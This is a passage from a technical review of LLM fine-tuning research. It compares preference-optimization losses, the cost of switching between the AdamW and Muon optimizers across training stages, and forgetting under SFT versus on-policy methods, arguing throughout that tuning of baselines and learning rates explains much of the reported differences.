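When β is very small, many of these differences disappear. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and ignoring length adjustments, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero approach the direction of DPO's gradient as β goes to zero. ASFT's gradient likewise approaches the direction of ORPO's. With Adam, the losses within each group would then train a model in nearly the same way.

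### SimPO's claim and its baseline

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers against its own. Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions and uses an older GPT-4 model for the comparison answers.

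The SimPO paper's DPO baseline was much better tuned than the baselines in most LoRA papers. The paper tested four learning rates for every method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and warned that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning. But it searched SimPO's other settings more widely than DPO's. DPO had three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), which gives 12 combinations with the learning rates, while SimPO had two values of β and six of γ, which gives 48.

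The lowest β tried for DPO also seems to have been too high. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best DPO results at β = 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Meng and colleagues had themselves found that a smaller β could improve AlpacaEval 2 scores when they started from a base version of Mistral 7B, the setting behind the 6.4-point claim.

SimPO's advantage in training time and memory does not depend on tuning. Because it uses no reference model, it took about 20% less time and 10% less memory to train than a standard DPO implementation, although Meng and colleagues note that a more careful DPO implementation could match the memory saving.

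### A common recipe for every loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues published the first version of their paper in February 2025 and the final one at ICML 2026. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with all eight losses. For instruction following, they first ran SFT on each model with about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained it on 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They also tested the 3B model separately on summarizing Reddit posts.

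They tried at least six values of β for each loss and up to four learning rates for each β, again from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The number of runs still varied. On the 8B model, SimPO's grid had 7 settings, because it used a single learning rate, while DPO's had 18 and NCA's 36.

In their original form, ORPO and ASFT combine SFT and preference training in one stage, without β. In a preliminary experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, these one-stage versions scored 14.8% and 14.5% on AlpacaEval 2. When a separate SFT stage came first and was followed by only the preference part of each loss, ORPO rose to 24.1% and ASFT to 16.4%, while DPO scored 23.4%. Most of ORPO's apparent weakness therefore came from the training recipe. The later experiments used the two-stage versions, so their results are for modified forms of ORPO and ASFT.

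They then added β to both losses. The original losses are the case β = 1, and the table compares this case, at its best learning rate, with a tuned β.

| Method and test | Gain from tuning β |
|---|---|
| ASFT, summarization (3B) | 43.4 points |
| ORPO, summarization (3B) | 7.0 points |
| ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 (8B) | 8.27 points |
| ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 (8B) | 3.46 points |

ASFT's best β for summarization was 0.001. At β = 1, the original form of the loss, the trained model won about 44% of comparisons with the reference summaries, up from 35.6% before preference training. Testing only that form would have made the loss look barely effective.

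With β and the learning rate tuned, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the summarization comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest, but with 500 test posts, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the top seven is mostly noise.

### The pairwise advantage at 8 billion weights

The difference is clearer on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and ratings from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions.

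| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

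Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on all three benchmarks. The average gap is 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Mistral 7B shows the same separation on both.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap by considering all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. Only the actual division gives a gap this large, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can produce. The same eight trained models were used for all three benchmarks, so the three results are not independent confirmations.

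ORPO and ASFT allow a more direct comparison because they use the same score and differ only in how the loss combines the two answers. ORPO leads by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues made two more matched pairs with scores from AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO. They tested these with Qwen2.5 models on six mathematics benchmarks, which need no AI judge. The pairwise forms led by 0.2 and 0.3 points with 7 billion weights, and by 2.4 and 0.9 points with 14 billion.

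The same experiment only partly supports the further claim that the choice of score plays a secondary role. On the 14-billion-weight model, the pairwise form with the f-DPO score averaged 28.4%, below all four of the standard pointwise methods, which reached about 31%, so a poor choice of score can lower results more than using a pointwise loss does. DPO's score and ORPO's odds score did about equally well, so the claim holds for those two.

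The learning-rate search leaves some doubt about the size of the pairwise advantage. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate tested, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. The rates spanned only a factor of 3.3, compared with roughly a thousand in the LoRA sweeps by Lee and colleagues. A lower rate might have helped the pointwise methods, and a higher one might have helped DPO and IPO. But the β search included larger values that would also have restrained the pointwise methods, and these gave worse results, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

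### Why comparing answers might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between prompts. A model may give high scores to both answers to one prompt and low scores to both answers to another. This shared level doesn't affect which answer ranks higher. It cancels in s₊ − s₋, so it doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but it does affect a pointwise loss.

Suppose β = 1 and the scores are s₊ = 3 and s₋ = 1, so the ranking is already correct. The DPO loss is 0.13 and the ASFT loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the margin and the DPO loss stay the same, but the ASFT loss drops to 0.63. ASFT therefore trains the model to make this shift even though the shift doesn't improve the ranking. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, such shifts use capacity that the model could have used for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

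They tested the idea on very small networks, with one to eight hidden units, using artificial preference data and 1,000 runs per setting. All losses reached the same accuracy when the data had no differences in level between prompts. When it had such differences, the pairwise losses did better at three hidden units, but the gap was small at one unit and vanished above four. They explain the language-model results the same way: summarization was easy enough for both types of loss to do well, instruction following was too hard for the 3B model with either type, and the 8B model was in between. Consistent with this, the pairwise 8B models also kept larger differences in level between prompts.

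A weakness of the account is that nobody measured difficulty or capacity independently. If a task can be too easy or too hard for a gap to appear, the account can fit almost any pattern after the fact. The 3B results are also less uniform than it implies. At that size, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard (p = 0.014), though by only 1.4 points on average, and the two types were level on MT-Bench. A stronger test would be to predict the size of the gap for a new model and dataset before training.

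The advantage also depends on the SFT stage. When that stage used only 3% of the UltraChat data, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to training on fixed sets of preference pairs, excluding training in which the model keeps producing new answers for comparison.

### Whether any rival beats DPO

On Llama 3.1 8B, all three pairwise rivals score higher than a well-tuned DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Their leads are much smaller than the differences Meng and colleagues found in a similar setup, with Llama 3 8B and the same two datasets. The table gives each method's score minus DPO's, in points.

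| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues | Arena-Hard, Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | +3.8 | +0.8 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| IPO | −3.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| ORPO | −6.0 | +1.4 | −5.1 | +1.9 |

SimPO keeps about a fifth of its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and a third of its lead on Arena-Hard. IPO and ORPO go from well behind DPO to slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2. β is again a likely reason for IPO's improvement, since its best value, 0.001, is a tenth of the smallest that Meng and colleagues tried. ORPO itself changed, with both β and a separate preference stage added. The base models and SFT settings also differ between the two studies, so tuning may not explain every change.

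SimPO's remaining 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard could be real. The 95% intervals overlap (17.1–20.8% for DPO and 19.6–23.4% for SimPO), but that does not prove the methods are equal. If the two errors are independent, the difference is about 1.8 times its standard error. Accounting for variation between training runs, which the intervals leave out, would make the result less certain.

The leads on AlpacaEval 2 are weaker evidence, because Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the settings by the same scores they report. This favors methods with erratic results. ORPO's best setting scored 28.3%, but its best three averaged 25.7%, below DPO's average of 26.2%. IPO and SimPO stayed slightly ahead of DPO, averaging 27.1% and 27.0%. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods also remained, with the best pointwise average at 22.8%.

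Results on other models show that pairwise losses can perform differently from one another. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, and their intervals do not overlap. This difference is larger than the average gap between the two types of loss on Llama 3.1 8B. But IPO scored 1.5 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, so the better choice depends on the benchmark.

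On the mathematics benchmarks, DPO had the highest average of the eight methods with both Qwen2.5 models, though ORPO nearly tied it on the larger one. SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points with each model. SimPO's best β was 20 both times, the highest value in the grid, so this time SimPO may have needed a wider search.

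## AdamW, Muon and the reported cost of switching optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Developers pretrained most open models with AdamW, but they used a newer optimizer, Muon, for some recent large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. Several papers report that fine-tuning works worse when it uses a different optimizer from pretraining. If they are right, anyone who fine-tunes an open model should use the same optimizer its developers did. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested the claim with learning rates tuned for each combination and found little sign that switching hurts, although one of their results suggests that it does.

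### How AdamW and Muon use a gradient

AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, as Adam does, and also shrinks every weight slightly at each update (weight decay).

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, using a running average of its gradient. This average is a sum of singular components of different strengths, and Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 before applying the update. If one component has strength 10 and another 0.1, plain gradient descent would move the matrix 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves it about equally far along both.

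Computing the components exactly at every update would be slow. Muon instead applies the formula

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to every strength x five times, which takes only matrix multiplications. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, so the result is only roughly 1. Muon works only on matrices inside the network, and AdamW still trains the rest, such as the embeddings that represent each token. Muon stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, which saves memory, but each of its updates takes more computation.

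### Matching the size of the updates

Without an adjustment, the same learning rate would change the weights by very different amounts under the two optimizers. Before multiplication by the learning rate, a Muon update to a matrix with m rows and n columns has min(m, n) singular values of 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(m, n). The matrix has mn entries, so their average square is 1/max(m, n). In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the typical entry therefore has a size of 1/64, or about 0.016, compared with about 0.2 to 0.4 for AdamW.

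Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, therefore multiply Muon's update by 0.2 × √max(m, n), which is 12.8 for this matrix. This makes the update's typical entry 0.2, which let them reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW. The adjustment is now common. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Kimi K2 uses the same factor of 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18.

Updates of the same typical size can still affect a model differently. If every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 update is 0.2, the update has a single component of strength 819. A Muon update of the same typical size has 4,096 components, each of strength 12.8. AdamW's real updates lie between these extremes, so matching the typical size makes a shared learning rate workable but not necessarily best for both optimizers. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), Muon's tuned learning rates for pretraining were higher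 than AdamW's even with matched update sizes.

### Reports of a mismatch

Liu and colleagues reported the problem first. They pretrained two versions of their 16-billion-parameter model Moonlight, one with AdamW and one with Muon, then fine-tuned each version with both optimizers on the Tulu3 data. All four runs started at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and they reported neither a learning-rate sweep nor repeated seeds. The table gives the average over four benchmarks of knowledge, code and mathematics.

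| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Muon | 55.7% | 59.2% |

The Muon-pretrained model did 3.5 points worse with AdamW than with Muon. The AdamW-pretrained model lost nothing on average from the switch to Muon, though it did 2.5 points worse on GSM8K.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, made a stronger case, because they swept the learning rate for every method and averaged over three seeds. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights each, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned them on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The Muon-pretrained model reached 14.38 with Muon and 14.84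 with Adam, while the Adam-pretrained model reached 14.95 with Adam and 15.13 with Muon. Muon's best learning rate on the Muon-pretrained model was the highest one tested, so a wider sweep could only have increased Muon's advantage on that model.

Qu and colleagues explain the effect by the kind of solution each optimizer tends to reach. In a simplified problem, they train a matrix W until it turns one input x into a given output y. For the input (3, 1) and the output 4, simplified versions of Adam and Muon both fit the data exactly but end with different weights. Adam reaches (1, 1), the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, while Muon reaches (1.2, 0.4), the solution that stretches inputs the least. They argue that fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining pulls the weights toward a different kind of solution and disrupts what the model learned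 in pretraining. Consistent with this, LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, reduced the gap by 78% on the Adam-pretrained model and 39% on the Muon-pretrained one.

Llama-2-7B was also fine-tuned with a sweep for each method. Full fine-tuning on mathematics scored 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The gap was 1.2 points on code, about the size of the variation between seeds, and zero on commonsense questions. With LoRA at rank 8, the two optimizers tied on mathematics.

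Poor tuning of the learning rate is therefore not an obvious explanation for the mathematics gap. The gap could come from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers, but Muon might also be worse at learning mathematics from a small dataset, whatever the pretraining. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no Muon-pretrained version of Llama-2-7B. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* gives some support to the second. It reports that models trained with Muon throughout can lose their advantage over models trained with AdamW throughout when the fine-tuning data are mathematical, possibly because models trained with Muon memorize examples more readily than they learn patterns.

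### Separating a mismatch from a better optimizer

Distinguishing these explanations requires testing all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning optimizer. Zhao and colleagues pretrained Llama-style models with 1.2 billion weights on 24 billion tokens, about 20 tokens per weight, and fine-tuned them on Tulu3. The table gives their scores averaged over six benchmarks and three fine-tuning seeds, with the learning rate tuned for each combination.

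| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| Column average | 16.4 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW improves the Muon-pretrained model by 1.8 points and the AdamW-pretrained model by 1.4 points. Most of the difference therefore comes from Muon being the better fine-tuning optimizer here, rather than from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. The Muon-pretrained model's result alone would be consistent with either explanation.

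The row effect is a row's average minus the overall average of 17.2. For pretraining with Muon, it is +0.7. The column effect, calculated the same way, is +0.8 for fine-tuning with Muon. If the two choices acted independently, the model trained with Muon in both stages would score 17.2 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 18.7. It scored 18.8, so the interaction is +0.1. If switching optimizers lowered scores, the interactions would be positive for matched optimizers and negative for mismatched ones. Here they are +0.1 and −0.1, both smaller in size than the variation between seeds.

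Zhao and colleagues extended this grid to mixtures of the two optimizers. Each update used Muon with probability 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and AdamW otherwise. They ran all 49 combinations of seven pretraining and seven fine-tuning mixtures, with three seeds each. If matching mattered, the interactions should be best where the two mixtures are equal and get worse as the mixtures differ more.

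### Continued pretraining at a shared and a tuned rate

Fine-tuning changes both the optimizer and the data. To isolate the optimizer, Zhao and colleagues first trained the seven models further on the same kind of data as before. At a shared learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the interactions favored matched optimizers, but Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination.

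The table shows how much continuing with Muon lowered the loss compared with continuing with AdamW. If models do better when the optimizer matches the one used in pretraining, this difference should grow as the share of Muon in pretraining rises.

| Share of Muon in pretraining | Muon's advantage at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Muon's advantage after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
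| 0.25 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 0.75 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

Models pretrained mostly with Muon did better at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ when they continued with AdamW. The shared rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was therefore too low for many of the mismatched runs, though it suited the AdamW-pretrained models. Tuning the rate removed most of the trend in the mixed rows.

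Tuning did not remove all of it. For the pure optimizers, in the first and last rows, the advantage differs by 0.0003 both before and after tuning. That is more than the variation between seeds, at most about 0.0001 in these runs, but too small to matter in practice. The choice of pretraining optimizer changed the loss by about 0.048, more than a hundred times as much. So this experiment is better evidence that switching hardly matters in continued pretraining than that a poor learning rate explains the larger gaps in other papers.

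### Supervised fine-tuning with more pretraining data

In supervised fine-tuning, matching the optimizer across stages had no consistent benefit over the full grid. The interaction was −0.2 points for AdamW in both stages, +0.2 for Muon in both, and between −0.6 and +0.3 for the matched mixtures. Scores rose steadily with the share of Muon in fine-tuning, by 1.6 points in total. A second grid with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ throughout gave similar results, as expected, since that rate was already the best in 41 of the 49 combinations.

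All of these models were pretrained on only about 20 tokens per weight, far fewer than most current models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the four pure combinations after pretraining on eight times as much data, again with tuned learning rates and three fine-tuning seeds.

| Pretraining, 193 billion tokens | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

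The interaction in this grid is 0.75 points, compared with 0.1 in the first grid. Muon gains 2.9 points over AdamW on the Muon-pretrained model and nothing on the AdamW-pretrained one. Variation between fine-tuning seeds is too small to explain this difference, though each row depends on a single pretraining run. The same calculation gives 0.76 points for Moonlight, which was also trained on much more data per weight than the models in the first grid.

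These results fit poorly with Zhao and colleagues' general conclusion that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers largely independently. They do support it for AdamW-pretrained models, which lost nothing from switching to Muon in either grid. But a Muon-pretrained model may lose several points when fine-tuned with AdamW, and more pretraining data may increase that loss. Confirming this would require more pretraining runs.

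### Public models

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six public models, all of which they describe as AdamW-pretrained, on Tulu3 with three seeds.

| Model | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 78.4 |

Muon leads on five of the six models, but only the difference on Llama-2-7B is large. Zhao and colleagues chose one learning rate per model and used it for both optimizers, so a separate sweep for AdamW might reduce the 3-point lead on Llama-2-7B. The lead of 17.2 to 15.8 on their own AdamW-pretrained model was not measured at a shared rate.

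Liu and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same data with the same peak learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Muon scored 4 points below Adam on GSM8K. In the later experiment, which used three seeds, the gap was 0.35 points, within the variation between runs. The earlier gap may have been noise, although the two teams' GSM8K scores differ by enough to suggest that their test procedures differed too.

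Llama-2-7B scored 1.9 points higher on GSM8K with Muon than with AdamW after training on Tulu3, but 4.3 points lower in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, who trained only on mathematics. Both results could be right, since a broad mixture of tasks may disturb a model's earlier knowledge less than a narrow dataset does.

The largest set of runs so far, on narrow datasets, also favors AdamW for AdamW-pretrained models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million weights, with a range of learning rates for each optimizer. It compares the optimizers by how much a model learned for a given amount of forgetting. AdamW consistently did better than Muon on AdamW-pretrained models, while neither was consistently better on Muon-pretrained ones. The 193-billion-token grid showed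 the reverse, because there only the Muon-pretrained model did clearly better with one optimizer. The studies differ in model size, data and measure, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

### Forgetting and reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues found that using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning reduced forgetting, once they accounted for the separate effect of each optimizer. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining data during supervised fine-tuning. For the AdamW-pretrained model, the loss rose by 0.49 with AdamW and 0.73 with Muon. For the Muon-pretrained model, it rose by 0.36 with AdamW and 0.38 with Muon. All these runs used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, so part of the pattern could come from the shared rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* avoids this weakness by comparing optimizers over a grid of learning rates, and it also finds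 less forgetting with matched optimizers.

In GRPO training on mathematics, AdamW and Muon performed almost equally well when each used its own best learning rate. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AdamW-pretrained model scored 7.6% with AdamW and 8.0% with Muon. The Muon-pretrained model scored 11.3% with both, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon. These differences are all within the variation between seeds.

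Muon's best learning rate in GRPO was two to four times AdamW's, even after the adjustment for update size. Muon's measured updates were somewhat smaller than intended, but AdamW's were at most 1.4 times as large, so size explains only part of the difference. The shape of the updates may explain more of it. AdamW's accumulated changes were concentrated in a few strong components, while Muon's were spread over hundreds, and at the same learning rate AdamW generally changed the model's answers more. Using the same rate for both optimizers would have been wrong for at least one of them.

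### Claimed speedups in pretraining

Comparisons of optimizers for pretraining have had a similar problem with weak baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, most of which their developers had described as 1.4 to 2 times as fast. An optimizer that is twice as fast reaches the same loss with half the data. Wen and colleagues showed that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage of the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Weak baselines may not explain every claim, since Liu and colleagues had searched for good AdamW settings and still found Muon about twice as efficient. The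 advantage may also persist in larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion weights, and that larger batches improved Muon's results but not AdamW's.

Zhao and colleagues took their pretraining settings largely from Wen and colleagues and used the same model size, but found a much larger lead for Muon. After 24 billion tokens, the loss was 2.943 with AdamW and 2.895 with Muon. Judging by how much AdamW improved with eight times the data, it would need roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens to match Muon, compared with the 1.1 times that Wen and colleagues found. The AdamW-pretrained models may therefore have been weaker than they could have been. This would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining with Muon (the row effect) but would not by itself create or hide an interaction.

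## Supervised fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities, which is called forgetting. LoRA tends to reduce forgetting, as does fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining. Several recent papers attribute forgetting mainly to SFT because it is off-policy, meaning that the example answers come from another source, such as a human expert or a larger model. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. These papers claim that off-policy training causes severe forgetting and on-policy training almost none. As in the earlier cases, much of the difference depends on the learning rate, but a fair comparison also requires deciding how much forgetting is acceptable.

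### Evidence that SFT forgets more

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The models also learned a lot. The eight mathematics models, for example, rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on a competition exam.

The figure of 33.2 is a plain average of 11 test results, two of which come from just three models that estimate the nutritional content of meals. Those two are losses of about 76 points each, and without them the average loss is 23.7 points. The nutrition models had trained for ten epochs on 40,000 meal descriptions, all in English. Afterwards they answered in English when the question was in another language, and invented nutritional values for requests unrelated to food.

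Tang and colleagues trained the nutrition models at a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵. They downloaded the other 16 models, whose developers presumably chose settings to improve mathematics or coding scores. The losses therefore show what SFT has done to some popular models, but not how much of the damage was avoidable.

The same paper reports that 11 models trained with reinforcement learning lost an average of only 0.2 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, whereas the mathematics and coding models lost 18.6 and 29.9 points. But the reinforcement learning runs started from models that SFT had already turned into reasoning models, with IFEval scores of 37% or 59%, so their scores may have had less room to fall.

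In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a better-controlled comparison of SFT and GRPO, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software call for a request). They trained dozens of models, with five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and five from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO. They compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

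Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on questions from the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's existing answers more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT pulls the model toward the answers in the examples, however far they are from the model's own.

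Two of their experiments with the classifier show that SFT does not have to cause forgetting. In one, they calculated which training labels would solve the task with the least change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the other, SFT on the outputs of a classifier trained with reinforcement learning matched that classifier's trade-off between task performance and forgetting. If forgetting depends on the distance from the original model, the learning rate could matter as much as the source of the training answers.

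### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed an on-policy method that needs only example answers. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the example answer. The student writes an answer of its own, and at every token the training program moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's:

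new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student

A typical α is 0.01. The teacher is useful because a model can often copy the approach of an example it is given. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tool-use problems from the question alone and all of them with the example. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, though the SFT figure would change with the learning rate.

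Shenfeld and colleagues reported that SDFT learned new tasks better than SFT and forgot much less. When a single model learned three tasks in a row, it lost each skill under SFT once training on the next task began, but kept all three under SDFT.

### Similar gains with very different losses

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated this test with two of the tasks, chemistry and then tool use. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32 for both methods, they saw the same pattern, and the SFT model lost most of its chemistry skill. They then changed only SFT's second stage, lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16. The SFT model then learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

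They also reran four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing* (2026), in which Howard Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting with SFT and little with GRPO. The new task was either IFEval or MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Each cell shows, in points, the change on the new task and then the average change on five other tests.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
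|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The original SFT settings were a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger model and 10⁻⁴ for the smaller one. The gentler settings used a fifth or a tenth of those rates, with batches of 16 or 32. Averaged over the four comparisons, the gentler settings reduced SFT's forgetting from 25.9 points to 1.9, compared with 0.9 for GRPO. SFT's gain barely changed, from 15.6 points to 15.3. So about 96% of the original difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO came from the settings.

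GRPO may still have a real advantage on the smaller model, where it lost about 3 points less than SFT. GRPO ran at only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a search might have improved its results too.

### Why a single best score is not enough

Tuning a method by its score on the new task, as most researchers do, can mislead when forgetting matters. Joshi and colleagues show this in three runs on tool use with Qwen2.5-7B.

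| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on tool use | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 26.1 | 10.7 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 25.1 | 1.4 |
| SDFT | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 26.1 | 0.6 |

Anyone choosing by tool-use score would pick the first SFT run and report that SFT forgets 18 times as much as SDFT. The second SFT run gains 1.03 points less on tool use, a difference of one test question out of 97, and loses 9.3 fewer points on earlier abilities.

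Neither SFT run is better on both measures, so ranking them requires a judgment about how much a lost point matters. Researchers can compare methods before making that judgment by drawing a frontier for each one. They plot gain against loss for every run and keep the runs that no other run beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A method is clearly better where its frontier shows more gain for the same loss. In this small example, SDFT is still ahead of both SFT runs, but it leads the second by one question and less than a point of retention.

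Joshi and colleagues mostly chose one run per method by subtracting the loss from the gain, which treats a lost point as exactly as important as a gained one. On questions from the US bar exam, this rule selected an SFT run that gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. When they allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the best SFT run gained only 7.3. If a lost point counts w times as much as a gained one, and the second run loses the full 2 points, the first run is better only when

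23.3 − 9.9w > 7.3 − 2w

which means w must be below about 2. A developer who cares more than twice as much about keeping old abilities should choose the second run.

*RL's Razor* also compared frontiers, which makes its result harder to explain by poor tuning. Its SFT grid even included a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16. In further SFT runs on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, high accuracy always came with substantial forgetting. Yet Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points on questions from the same chemistry collection with the 7-billion-weight model and lost only 1.4. They also had trouble reproducing all the forgetting that the SDFT paper reported for SFT, even when they selected settings by new-task score alone, and they do not know why. Differences in the example answers or test procedure are possible explanations, but nobody has tested them.

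### SFT and SDFT after tuning

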